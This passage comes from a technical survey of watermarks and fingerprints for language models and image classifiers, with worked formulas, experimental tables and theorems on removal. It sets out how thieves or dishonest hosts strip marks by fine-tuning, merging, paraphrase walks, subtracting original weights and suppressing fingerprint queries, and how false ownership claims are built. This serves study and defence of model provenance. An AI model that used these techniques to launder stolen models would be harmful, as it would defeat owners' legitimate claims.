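An owner can avoid this extra training by adding random noise directly to the weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds the noise to the biases in the final layer, which are fixed amounts added to each token's score. The method draws a secret change Δ for each token from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. Tokens with a positive change become more likely, and the others less likely.

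With access to the suspect's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases, multiplies each difference by the secret change for that token, and adds the products:

weight score = Σᵢ (suspect biasᵢ − original biasᵢ) × Δᵢ

The score is around zero for biases unrelated to the key and, for an unaltered copy, equals the sum of the squared changes, or about ε² times the vocabulary size. The detector requires the score to reach a set fraction of the expected value and the suspect's biases to be not too far from the marked ones.

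An owner who has only a text can score it by adding up the secret changes for its tokens, counting each different token once. If ε is 0.5 and the text contains 64 different tokens, unmarked text would score around zero, with a standard deviation of 4. Marked text would score about 16 if the model always had many equally likely tokens to choose from, but real text offers less choice. In tests on answers of about 300 tokens, the detector found at least 80% of marked answers when ε was 0.5 or more.

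Xue and colleagues note that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have no final-layer biases by default. The owner would have to add them, and a thief could easily find and delete them.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, avoid this problem by adding the noise, ξ, to weights the model already has, in a single layer. Their detector calculates the gradient g, which is the direction in which changing those weights would make the text more likely. Text from the marked model should be more likely with the noise than without it, so the noise and the gradient should point in similar directions:

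ψ = (ξ · g)/(σ‖g‖)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose there are only two weights, the noise values are 0.02 and −0.01, σ is 0.01, and the gradient is (3, −4). The top of the fraction is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, and the bottom is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so ψ is 2. For a false-positive rate of 1%, ψ has to be at least 2.33, so this text would narrowly fail the test.

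The false-positive rate is correct for any text written without knowledge of the key, including human writing. Block and colleagues found GaussMark somewhat harder to detect than a green-list watermark but less harmful to text quality. The detector needs the original model and, according to Xue and colleagues, the prompt, which the owner often won't have.

### Competing owners and false claims

Anyone who downloads a marked model can add another watermark. When Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit message, it corrupted 30.9% of the first message's bits in a small layer but only 0.4% in a large one. When both messages survive, as in the large layer, a judge would need other evidence to tell which was added first.

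Adi and colleagues found that adding a second trigger set also left the first one in place. Further training weakened the second set much more than the first, but a judge could not safely use this difference to identify the thief. The first set was stronger because it had been part of training from the start, and an honest owner who added a watermark later might have the weaker set.

A false claimant may not need to change the model. With Uchida and colleagues' method, the claimant could draw a random matrix and reverse the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. Applying the new matrix to the model's weights would then produce the claimant's message, even though it was never embedded in them.

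Owners therefore need a dated commitment. Before releasing the model, the laboratory commits to its name, the model and the secret key, much as a trainer does in a zero-knowledge proof, and publishes the commitment on a public time-stamped list. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for trigger sets in which a judge tests both the accuser's model and the suspect model, checks the commitment, and gives priority to the earlier date. A thief could not commit to the model before obtaining it, but could commit before the laboratory if the laboratory forgot to do so before release.

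Registration dates don't stop a dishonest accuser from preparing a claim against models that don't exist yet. Liu and colleagues did this with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An image that fools one classifier often fools others in the same way. The accuser registers such images as triggers, waits for a competitor to train a model, and then falsely claims to have found a watermark in it. The attack succeeded in realistic settings against all the schemes they tested, including Adi and colleagues', and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

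In the 20-trigger example, the false-alarm rate was 9 in a trillion because an unrelated model had a 0.1 chance of matching each label. If specially made images raised that chance to 0.8, an unrelated model would match 15 or more labels about 80% of the time. Adi and colleagues' proof against false ownership claims assumed that models label unfamiliar images at random, and adversarial examples break this assumption.

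The judge could demand more matches, but then more real thieves would escape by altering their copies. A better remedy would be to draw the labels at random in public, after the accuser has committed to the images but before the model is trained. An unrelated model would then match each label with probability 0.1 again, however carefully the accuser had chosen the images. Natural fingerprints need a different solution because nobody plants their answers. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods and proposes a new type of fingerprint designed to resist them.

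### Fragile watermarks

A watermark built to survive changes shows where a model came from but does not reveal tampering. If an attacker plants a backdoor in a laboratory's marked model, the detector will still identify the laboratory as the model's source.

Text watermarks have the same problem, since an attacker can change one important number in a marked document without removing the watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two signals into the text. One survives edits, and the other breaks when a reader could notice the edit. If only the first remains, the detector reports tampering.

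A fragile model watermark breaks when somebody changes the model's weights. Gao, Tang and Yin (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, use pairs of test inputs on either side of the boundary between two of a classifier's answers, so that a small shift of the boundary in either direction should change an answer. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes slightly altered images for which weight changes of around 0.0001 show up in the classifier's output probabilities.

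An insurer that rented a classifier through a website could not hash the provider's copy, but it could send fragile test inputs, whose answers are likely to change if the model is altered, and compare the answers with the original ones. A provider that recognised these inputs could answer them with the original model and use the altered one for everything else. An attacker might also find a change that leaves the test answers intact. Legitimate quantization, meanwhile, could change the answers and cause a false alarm. Language models are harder to test because they often choose words at random, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question.

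Other fragile watermarks are embedded in the weights. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a hash cannot show where tampering happened or repair the damage. It cites a method that uses the 12 least significant bits of each weight to locate altered blocks and partly restore the model's performance. Losing those bits matters little in a 32-bit weight, but they would take up three quarters of a 16-bit weight, a common size for language models.

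Hashing can also locate tampering if the publisher hashes each block separately, as Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry does. The insurer could then repair the model completely by downloading a clean, signed copy. An insurer that has the file therefore has little reason to prefer a fragile watermark.

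## Experiments on removing model watermarks and fingerprints

A laboratory that wants to recognise a stolen copy of its model needs a robust watermark, which, unlike a fragile one, survives changes made to the model after release. Someone who quantizes or fine-tunes the model for ordinary use may damage the watermark without knowing it is there. A thief who wants to destroy it can choose the most effective method, so a watermark that survives ordinary changes may not survive a deliberate attack.

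Independent tests of a watermark are more informative than tests by its designers. Designers who find an attack that defeats their watermark will usually change the watermark before publishing, so it tends to do well in the tests they report. Watermarks have done badly in several of the largest independent tests.

### Early tests on image classifiers

In 2021 Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks for image classifiers against 29 ways of altering or copying a model. Each watermark's designers had called it robust. The eleven included the trigger set of Adi and colleagues and the bits that Uchida and colleagues hid in a model's weights. The tests used two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet.

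An attack succeeded if the owner could no longer detect the watermark and the classifier was still about as accurate as before. The accuracy condition is needed because anyone can remove a watermark by making the model useless. The researchers also timed the attacks, since a thief gains little from one that takes as long as training a new classifier.

The researchers counted a watermark as robust if its owner could choose settings that let it survive every attack. None of the eleven watermarks met this standard. No single attack from the earlier literature removed all eleven, but the researchers found combinations of attacks that did, while keeping the classifiers accurate.

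Some attacks change the model, for example by fine-tuning it or deleting weights. Others change the input, perhaps by compressing or smoothing each image before classification, so that a trigger no longer quite matches the one the owner planted. A thief can also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, and the new model may not learn the watermark. Most of the watermarks' designers had not said whether their claims covered imitation. Several watermarks failed against methods that researchers already used for other purposes but had never tried as attacks.

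### Ordinary changes to language models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models in 2025, with no thief involved. They tested whether a watermark in a model's text survives routine changes to open-weight models, a property they call durability. They used several earlier methods to watermark Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. After each change to the model, they had it write 100 news-article continuations of 200 tokens each.

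The table shows the percentage of these texts that the detector caught when set to flag 5% of unmarked texts. It covers the three earlier methods that were easiest to detect at the start.

| Change to the model | Green-list rule trained into the weights | Noise in final-layer biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Deleting half the weights | 100% | Not tested | 97% |
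| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| 500 steps of adapter training on general text | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% | 67% | 69% |

A fourth method fell from 81% to 9% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text, close to the 5% expected from a model with no watermark. Each figure is based on only 100 texts and could be off by up to ten percentage points, but errors of that size would not change the pattern.

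Quantization and pruning (deleting weights) do little harm to a watermark because their developers try to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on general text can remove it because this trains the model to choose words as human writers do, and human writers have no preference for the watermark's secret green tokens. The person doing the fine-tuning has no reason to notice that the watermark is gone. Text from the green-list model became slightly more natural after 500 steps, by the measure Gloaguen and colleagues used.

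The figures for noisy biases overstate how well the mark resists removal, because a thief could delete the biases. Adapter training does not change them directly, which explains the 94%. The merge figure arises because the unmarked original has no such biases, so merging only shrinks the noise. Because the merging method follows an arc rather than a straight line, an even merge keeps sin 45°, or about 71%, of the noise. If the marked model contributes only a tenth, the merge keeps sin 9°, or about 16%, and detection falls to 35%.

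How much these losses matter depends on what the owner wants to find out. A detector that catches 24% of marked texts is nearly useless for deciding whether the model wrote one suspicious essay, but it is much more useful if the owner can collect 100 texts from a single suspect model. At a 5% false-positive rate, an unmarked model would produce about 5 flagged texts, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the fine-tuned copy would produce about 24. The owner could almost certainly tell the two apart, provided the false-positive rate holds for the kind of text the suspect model writes.

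Longer watermark training makes a watermark somewhat more likely to survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the green-list rule into GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general text, the detector caught 84% of texts, compared with 73% after the usual training. After as many steps on mathematics, it caught 91% instead of 66%. When they trained a model on the watermark from the beginning, the detector caught 96% after fine-tuning on mathematics but only 79% after fine-tuning on general text. This much training would be expensive for a large model, and the gains on GPT-2 may not carry over.

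### Fading in the subject of the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning weakens the watermark fastest in the kind of text that the model is learning to write. Fine-tuning on mathematics appears to do little damage in the table, but the detector was run on news articles there. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested mathematical text instead, the watermark had weakened much more.

Several of the same researchers measured this effect on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026). They used a stricter standard, setting their detector to flag only 1% of unmarked texts. Before fine-tuning, it detected the watermark in 99% of the green-list model's German texts and 96% of its mathematical ones.

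| Fine-tuned on | Detected in English | Detected in German | Detected in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35% | 14% | 25% |
| Mathematics | 35% | 41% | 21% |

In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) found a larger gap after fine-tuning a green-list version of Llama-2-7B on examples of following instructions. Their detector caught 95% of the model's news articles but only 9% of its answers to instructions. Part of this gap may arise because answers to instructions can be more predictable than news, and a green-list watermark is weak in predictable text.

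This makes detection harder for a laboratory whose model a firm has fine-tuned for insurance claims, because the texts the laboratory can most easily obtain are answers about insurance, where the watermark has faded most. If the firm's website accepts other requests, the laboratory could ask for a news story instead.

### A dishonest host

When an owner tests a suspect model through a company's website, the company controls which questions reach the model and which answers come back. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest host could do with this control.

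The host in these experiments has the model's weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but does not know the owner's secret choices. It wants to keep its customers, so the model must stay useful. It has no other model of equal quality. If it had one, it could use that model to reword every answer, but it would have little reason to steal this one.

Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting methods on Llama and Qwen models with roughly one billion and eight billion parameters. They planted or found 16 or 128 fingerprints per model and measured the models' usefulness on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Most of the methods failed, including one that Nasery had helped design.

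Each method had at least one of four weaknesses. The most common was relying on an exact response. If the owner expects "marmalade" and the host blocks that word, the check fails even though the fingerprint is still in the weights.

Altering every answer would annoy customers, but the host often does not need to. Models tend to be unusually confident when they repeat something they have memorised, so the host can tell which answers to alter. The owner cannot easily fix this. Training the fingerprint less thoroughly makes it harder to detect, but ordinary fine-tuning is then more likely to erase it.

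Some fingerprints also rely on queries that look suspicious. An automated search for queries that produce a chosen response often finds strings of word fragments from several languages, which no customer would type. The host can refuse these queries and lose almost no legitimate business.

The remaining weakness affects fingerprints that use a statistical pattern. A method by Gloaguen and three colleagues is meant to watermark a model's text only on a chosen subject, such as health, but Nasery and colleagues found the watermark in about 35% of responses to unrelated prompts. A host can therefore learn part of the pattern from ordinary text and counteract it.

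The paper reports attack success rates of 100% for eight of the ten methods, 94% for EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts about fictitious novels, and 65% for the subject-specific watermark. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the attacks completely bypass authentication for all ten methods.

Even some of the 100% figures depend on how strictly the owner checks the answers. FPEdit, for example, plants short phrases by editing the model's weights directly. When the owner accepted the expected phrase anywhere in the answer, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time and reduced the model's usefulness by about a tenth. With EditMF, when the owner asked each question in four ways and needed only one correct answer, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on a Qwen model but only about 70% on a Llama model.

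### How many fingerprints have to survive

These success rates are per query, but an ownership dispute is about the whole model. Suppose the owner has planted 16 invented facts, such as the name of the hero in a nonexistent novel. An unrelated model is very unlikely to reproduce any of them, so a judge might be satisfied with two correct answers. If the attack suppresses each answer independently 94% of the time, the owner has about a 25% chance of getting at least two correct answers. If it suppresses each answer 70% of the time, the chance is about 97%.

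The subject-specific watermark also survives the attack better than the 65% figure suggests. After the attack, about 35 in 100 answers still passed a statistical test that an unmarked answer should pass only one time in 100, so an owner who asked many questions would have strong evidence. Nasery and colleagues agree that more queries would help, but warn that a host might notice a run of questions about one subject and block them. They consider the watermark more secure than memorised responses.

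Such calculations do not help when the attack suppresses every fingerprint response. Nasery and colleagues recommend that designers use queries that look like normal questions and responses that the model gives with ordinary confidence. They also advise against relying on exact wording, and recommend making fingerprints independent so that discovering one does not expose the rest. They did not test methods that examine the weights, or models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

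### Watermarks from 2026

Two further schemes protect a model through secret inputs. *SAME* (Song, Shen et al., 2026) gives a language model a second, private vocabulary. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2026) makes the triggers in image classifiers harder for an attacker to imitate. OpenStamp (Bakshi et al.) and the method of Scharff et al. watermark the text that a language model writes.

The designers of these four schemes ran the tests themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about the results. The table shows what each team's main experiments covered.

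| Scheme | Ordinary changes tested | Deliberate removal tested | Not in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Quantization, instruction tuning | Paraphrasing, adapter training on web text, retraining the final layer | Merging |
| Merge-resistant training | Fine-tuning, merging | None | Quantization, pruning |
| SAME | Fine-tuning on nine datasets | Two methods for erasing triggers | Merging, quantization |
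| SEW | None separately | Six attacks, including fine-tuning and pruning | Training an imitation |

### Practising for a merge

Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, so if merging destroys a text watermark, users will often remove it by accident. Scharff and colleagues tried to prevent this by simulating merges during training. At each step, their program temporarily blends the model with its unwatermarked original in a random proportion, then adjusts the model so that the blend produces watermarked text.

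Merge-resistant training made a large difference for two other text watermarks. With ordinary training, an even merge with the unmarked original cut detection from 88% to about 7% for one and from 90% to about 2% for the other. With merge-resistant training, detection after the merge was about 88% and 87%, respectively. Detection of GaussMark, which the researchers had not designed or retrained, fell from 89% to 34%.

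A more realistic test merged a version of the model fine-tuned on mathematics with one fine-tuned on German. The ordinary green-list watermark was detectable in 35% of the merged model's English texts, 22% of the German and 8% of the mathematical. With merge-resistant training, the figures were 47%, 70% and 53%.

These rates were higher than for either fine-tuned model alone. A likely explanation is that each round of fine-tuning pushed the weights in a different direction, so averaging would weaken both changes but keep more of the watermark the two models shared.

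Merge-resistant training did little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. After one round of fine-tuning, the detector caught between 17% and 54% of texts, depending on the training data and the kind of text, much the same as with the ordinary watermark. The benefit of merge-resistant training also depends on the merging method. One popular method keeps the largest changes to the weights instead of averaging them all. When the marked model was merged with its unmarked original this way, even the ordinary watermark was detectable in 70% to 82% of texts. When the two fine-tuned versions were merged this way, the ordinary watermark was detectable in 9% to 59% of texts, compared with 31% to 78% for the merge-resistant one.

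The watermark lowered the model's score on a test of mathematical word problems from 85% to 82%, about the same drop as with an ordinary green-list watermark. Scharff and colleagues assume that users are not trying to remove the watermark, so their results don't show whether it would survive a thief's attempts to do so.

### OpenStamp

Bakshi and colleagues considered a thief in their work on OpenStamp, which alters the model's final layer to make words from one of several secret lists more likely. The meaning of the preceding text determines which list is used. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to select the same list, and rewording removes less of the watermark.

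In one test of a watermark for open-weight models, another language model paraphrased the watermarked texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still caught 91% of paraphrases of text from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B. With noisy biases, the best earlier watermark for open-weight models, the detection rate was about 72% for each model.

They then simulated an attempt to remove the watermark by training an adapter on about 60 million tokens of web text. All the watermarks weakened as training went on, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect. This is a milder test than the full fine-tuning that did so much damage in the experiments of Gloaguen and colleagues. If the adapters left the final layer unchanged, as many do, OpenStamp would have had the same advantage as noisy biases.

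After instruction tuning, the detector caught all of OpenStamp's news texts and 70% of its answers to instructions. On the answers, the detection rate was 71% for noisy biases and 30% for GaussMark. Quantization had almost no effect.

A thief might instead discard the final layer and train a new one. Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens, and the text was still far worse than the original model's by their measure of quality. But they retrained only that layer, and a thief with a larger budget might do better.

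A model owner who uses OpenStamp must keep the original final layer private, because anyone with both the original and watermarked versions could subtract one from the other and find the watermark. A laboratory can therefore use OpenStamp on a new model but not on one it has already released, a restriction that matters more for some laboratories than any of these results.

### A private vocabulary

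A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Song and colleagues create a second, secret list for every token and train the model to work with both. The owner can then ask a question using the secret lists, which a model without this training should not be able to process correctly. Song and colleagues expect the secret lists to keep working as long as the model keeps its general language ability, because they depend on that ability.

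In the main test, the owner asks the model in code which watermark it carries and looks for a special marker in the answer. Song and colleagues planted the watermark once in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, then fine-tuned nine separate copies on different datasets. The marker appeared every time in all nine copies. They also planted five kinds of conventional trigger, using the data for each task, and detected them between 11% and 100% of the time.

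A more flexible test asks ordinary questions in code and checks whether the answers make sense, but it worked much less well on some tasks than on others. The model correctly classified 68% of film reviews as positive or negative, but answered only 28% of questions correctly on a four-choice exam. Guessing would give 25%, so a judge could learn very little from the exam result.

Song and colleagues also tried two methods other researchers had developed for erasing hidden triggers. One had little effect, and the other damaged the model's understanding of both the private code and normal language. When the team repaired the model with ordinary training data, both abilities recovered together. This supports the idea that the two are hard to separate, although the main results measure the quality of the coded answers, not how often the marker appeared.

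In another experiment, training on deliberately disturbed inputs made the model worse at interpreting the private code. In one published example, it answered a coded question about phones with a sentence about adding two numbers. Its normal answer to the same question had become repetitive, so this attack harmed the model too.

The owner has to feed numbers directly into the model to use the private code, and an ordinary website does not allow this. SAME therefore suits a suspect model that the owner can download. The dishonest host that Nasery and colleagues describe could defeat SAME by accepting only text.

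### Narrower triggers

Many attacks on image classifiers work because a trigger does not have to be exact. A classifier that has learned to respond to one small patch of pixels will usually respond to similar patches. An attacker who reconstructs any of these patches can train the classifier to ignore it, which often destroys the response to the real trigger too.

Qiu and colleagues reduce the number of patches that work. They train the classifier on images that carry slightly altered triggers but keep their correct labels, so that it learns to react only to patches very close to the real trigger. On CIFAR-10, this cut the random noise that the trigger could tolerate to about a tenth. The trigger consists of 6 × 6 pixels in three colours, or 108 numbers. If the usable patches form a ball in 108 dimensions, shrinking its radius to about a tenth reduces its volume by a factor of about 10^107.

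Without this extra training, three attacks that reconstruct triggers left the watermark working on only 3% to 8% of trigger images. With it, the watermark worked on 98% to 99%, and the classifier was 91% to 92% accurate. Fine-tuning and pruning removed the watermark only when they were strong enough to ruin the classifier.

Qiu and colleagues also ran the three attacks on ten earlier watermarks, and each fell to 63% or less under at least one attack. Different attacks worked on different watermarks, as Lukas and colleagues had found. For example, the trigger set of Adi and colleagues kept 97% of its responses under one attack and 15% under another.

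Narrow triggers cannot fully explain SEW's success. One of the earlier watermarks tolerated almost as little noise as SEW, but an attack still reduced it to 4%. Qiu and colleagues accept that other features of a watermark also affect its robustness.

A narrow trigger is also easier to spoil with noise. When the researchers added enough noise to every image to cut the watermark's success rate from 100% to 15%, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 63%. The noise damaged the watermark more than the classifier, but few thieves would accept such a large loss of accuracy.

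Qiu and colleagues did not test imitation, arguing that anyone with enough data and computing power to train an imitation would probably build their own model instead. Lukas and colleagues took the threat more seriously, citing evidence that a thief can imitate even a large model for a fraction of the cost of retraining it.

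## Mathematical results on how robust a watermark can be

Under a 2023 theorem, an attacker can remove any watermark from a model's outputs, such as an essay or a picture. Under a 2024 theorem, an attacker cannot remove a particular watermark from a model's weights. The two theorems are compatible because they concern watermarks in different places. A student who rewrites a marked essay has not changed the model, so its next essay will carry the watermark again, whereas a thief who erases the watermark from the weights removes it from every later essay.

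### How a random walk removes a watermark from an output

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with feasible computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark has to survive only a stated set of changes, such as edits to a tenth of the words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge how well an output answers the prompt and can make suitable random changes to it. These changes must have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and, over many steps, be able to lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

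Suppose a chatbot writes a watermarked guide to making a flood claim. An attacker replaces a few words at random, keeps the change if the new version is at least as good, and otherwise undoes it and tries another. The guide's meaning can change, as long as it answers the prompt equally well. It might begin as advice about photographing damage and end as advice about finding receipts.

After enough steps, the final text hardly depends on where the walk started, just as a well-shuffled pack of cards does not depend on its original order. This defeats the detector because a usable detector needs a low false-positive rate. If it wrongly flags any text chosen without the key at most 5% of the time, it will also flag the final text only about 5% of the time. The attack therefore succeeds with probability of at least

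(1 − false-positive rate) × (1 − remaining dependence on the starting text).

With a false-positive rate of 10%, the basic theorem guarantees the attacker a success rate of only about 45%, because it assumes only that the walk works from starting texts of at least median quality. The guaranteed rate approaches 90% if the walk also works from poorer texts. The number of changes the attacker has to try depends on how quickly the walk becomes independent of its starting text and how often a change preserves quality.

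Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news articles written by Llama-2-7B. A small language model proposed the changes, and other models judged them. The average detection score for a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the 1.645 needed to flag a text at a 5% false-positive rate, so many individual texts may still have been above the threshold. The average scores for two other text watermarks fell to 1.5 and 0.7. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. When the small model wrote articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's in all 40 comparisons, so the attack did not rely on a model that could write as well as Llama.

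### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. To see whether text can still be traced to its original after a long walk of edits, they showed a language model two original texts and an edited version of one, and asked which original had been edited. They used seven editing methods, with up to 1,000 steps for single-word edits and 100 to 250 for larger ones. Language models identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases needed a stronger model.

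The walks had therefore not mixed as the theorem requires. But an attacker can succeed well before that point, because a text can lose its watermark while still resembling the original. The results of the removal attacks show this happening:

| Watermark | Best editing method after human review | Watermark removed | Removed without loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Replacing six tokens at a time | 32% | 23% |
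| SIR, whose green list depends on meaning | Rewriting one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive, which marks only less predictable words | Rewriting the whole document | 45% | 18% |

The last column is approximate because reviewers checked only 20 texts per row. Harel-Canada and colleagues emphasise the averages over all seven editing methods, which are 26% before review and 10% after. A real attacker would choose the best method, so the table is a better guide to the danger than these averages.

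The attacker's ability to judge quality was also limited. The best automatic judge, a specially trained GPT-4o, scored an F1 of 77.4% against human judgements. F1 combines the share of approved edits that were good with the share of good edits that were approved. The removal attacks used a cheaper judge that scored about 70%. These were 2024 models, and language models have improved greatly since, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what an attacker could do in late 2026.

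A more lasting objection is that small edits may be unable to turn some good texts into others without producing bad ones along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*, which would probably produce muddled stories in between. An attacker may not need to go that far if unmarked texts are nearby, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the attack will succeed.

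Weak watermarks remain useful even if both assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI-generated text out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating or misinformation take more effort. Removal can be slow. One program for rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take almost six hours. A student might do this for one essay, but a company selling answers from a stolen model would have to do it for every answer.

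### When half the bits are random

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove a numerical limit for watermarks that hide a string of symbols in the output. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by contrast, does not specify how much of an output an attacker has to change. The limit concerns watermarks whose detector is sound, meaning it almost never flags unmarked content, and robust, meaning it still recognises the string after tampering.

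Suppose the string consists of bits, and the attacker replaces each one with the result of a coin toss. About half the bits stay the same, but the new string is random and independent of the old one. No detector can be both robust, which requires flagging this string as an altered watermark, and sound, which requires rejecting it as unmarked. The limit on robustness is therefore half the bits, and even a detector that flags half of all unmarked strings would miss this attack about half the time.

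This argument works only if the bits are effectively random. If an attacker flipped every bit, a detector could look for the opposite of the original string. The theorem is that no detector can withstand *every* attack that changes slightly more than half the bits, because coin tossing is one such attack.

If each symbol has *q* possible values, the limit is 1 − 1/*q*, or 75% for four values. If each symbol is a text token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 99.999%, which is hardly a restriction. The theorem matters much more when the watermark uses bits, because the limit is then 50%.

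Francati and colleagues also show that a simple scheme can withstand independent changes at any rate below the limit. The owner uses a secret random string as the watermark and counts how many bits of a suspect string differ from it. With 1,000 bits, the owner might flag any string that differs in fewer than 450. An unrelated string would differ in about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the false-positive rate is below one in a thousand. If an attacker flipped each bit of the watermark with probability 40%, about 400 bits would differ, and the owner would almost always detect the watermark.

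They then attacked an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song that encodes 16,384 bits as plus and minus signs in the numbers from which the model generates a picture. Noise, blur and colour changes altered at most 26% of the recovered signs. Heavy JPEG compression altered 32%, and the watermark remained detectable. But cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512-pixel image and enlarging it back to full size altered nearly half the signs, with almost no visible effect. In more than a thousand tests, the decoder never recovered the hidden string.

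This is strong evidence against the decoder but weaker evidence that the watermark had reached the theoretical limit. The theorem assumes that each sign changes independently, which is not true of cropping. The scheme also has a separate detector, which Francati and colleagues describe as more reliable than the decoder they tested. In their published example, 48.07% of the signs had changed. An unrelated string would differ in about half of the signs, and 48.07% is almost five standard deviations below that, so an owner who knew the exact string could still have recognised it. The scheme gives up this advantage by using a different string for each image, which helps keep the watermark hidden.

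### Why removing noise from the weights can be hard

Christ and colleagues' positive theorem concerns the watermark that adds secret random noise to the biases in a model's final layer. The attacker sees the marked biases but not the originals. The theorem assumes that the attacker's best guess about the originals is a normal distribution centred on the marked values, meaning the attacker knows roughly how large the noise is but not which direction it moved each bias.

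The original and marked models, each with *n* biases, can be pictured as two points in *n*-dimensional space, separated by a flat boundary perpendicular to the line joining them. The detector recognises models on the marked side, so the attacker has to cross the boundary. The shortest route is straight towards the original, but the attacker does not know that direction. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary.

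Let Δ be the secret noise and *u* the attacker's change. The detector's score is

(Δ + *u*) · Δ = ‖Δ‖² + *u* · Δ.

Suppose there are 50,000 biases and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The length of the noise, ‖Δ‖, is then about 112, and the score before any attack is about 12,500. If the threshold is half that score, the attacker has to lower the score by about 6,250. An attacker who knew the noise could do this by subtracting half of the noise from the biases, a change of length about 56.

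Without that knowledge, the attacker's change is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. A change of length 112 typically moves the score by only 56. To have even a 16% chance of lowering the score by 6,250, the attacker needs a change of length 12,500, about 112 times the length of the watermark. In general, adding the watermark takes a change of length proportional to √*n*, while removing it takes a change of length at least about *n*/√(log *n*).

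The theorem measures loss of quality by distance from the original biases, so such a large change counts as ruining the model. Distance is an imperfect measure, because adding the same large number to every bias moves them far from their original values without changing any of the model's word probabilities. An owner could correct for this particular trick by subtracting the average bias.

A second theorem covers detection from text. It applies when the text contains enough different tokens, the model had enough freedom in choosing them, and the attacker changes only the final-layer biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that changing other weights would not help the attacker, but they leave the proof to later work.

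The guarantee is also weak for short texts. With noise of 0.3, the proof shows that the chance of missing the watermark is at most e^(−0.0081*T*), where *T* is the number of different tokens. Getting this bound below 1% takes about 570 different tokens. In the paper's tests, answers were up to 300 tokens long, and most contained fewer than 100 different tokens. With noise of 0.5, about 74 would be enough, but stronger noise can harm the text.

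In experiments, Christ and colleagues attacked the watermark by adding more random noise to the biases. When the attacker's noise was as strong as the watermark noise, the detector still caught more than 80% of texts for watermark noise of 0.6 or more. Doubling the attacker's noise reduced the quality score to zero at the strongest setting, while the detector still caught at least half the texts. These results agree with the theorem, but the simulated attacker knew as little as the theorem assumes and did not try to learn the watermark noise.

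### What real attackers know

Attackers often know much more. As with OpenStamp, anyone who has the unmarked model can find the secret by subtracting its values from those of the marked model. Most attackers don't even need the unmarked model, because prominent open-weight designs have no final-layer biases. The original values are therefore effectively all zero, and the attacker knows them exactly.

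Even if a future design included such biases, an attacker might still learn the noise from the model's text. Bakshi and colleagues note that the noise favours the same tokens in every context, and that researchers have reverse-engineered watermarks of this kind. Fine-tuning on human writing also provides information about the noise, so the sharp fall in detection after full fine-tuning does not contradict the theorem.

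There is less theory for trigger sets. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether a network of limited size exists that matches the marked one on all ordinary inputs but gives a different answer to at least one trigger. When the precision of the weights is limited, it places this problem in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which probably includes problems harder than those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Being in this class only puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, so the result does not show that removal is hard. A real thief's task is also easier in one respect, because the copy need not match the original perfectly.

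### How the positive and negative theorems fit together

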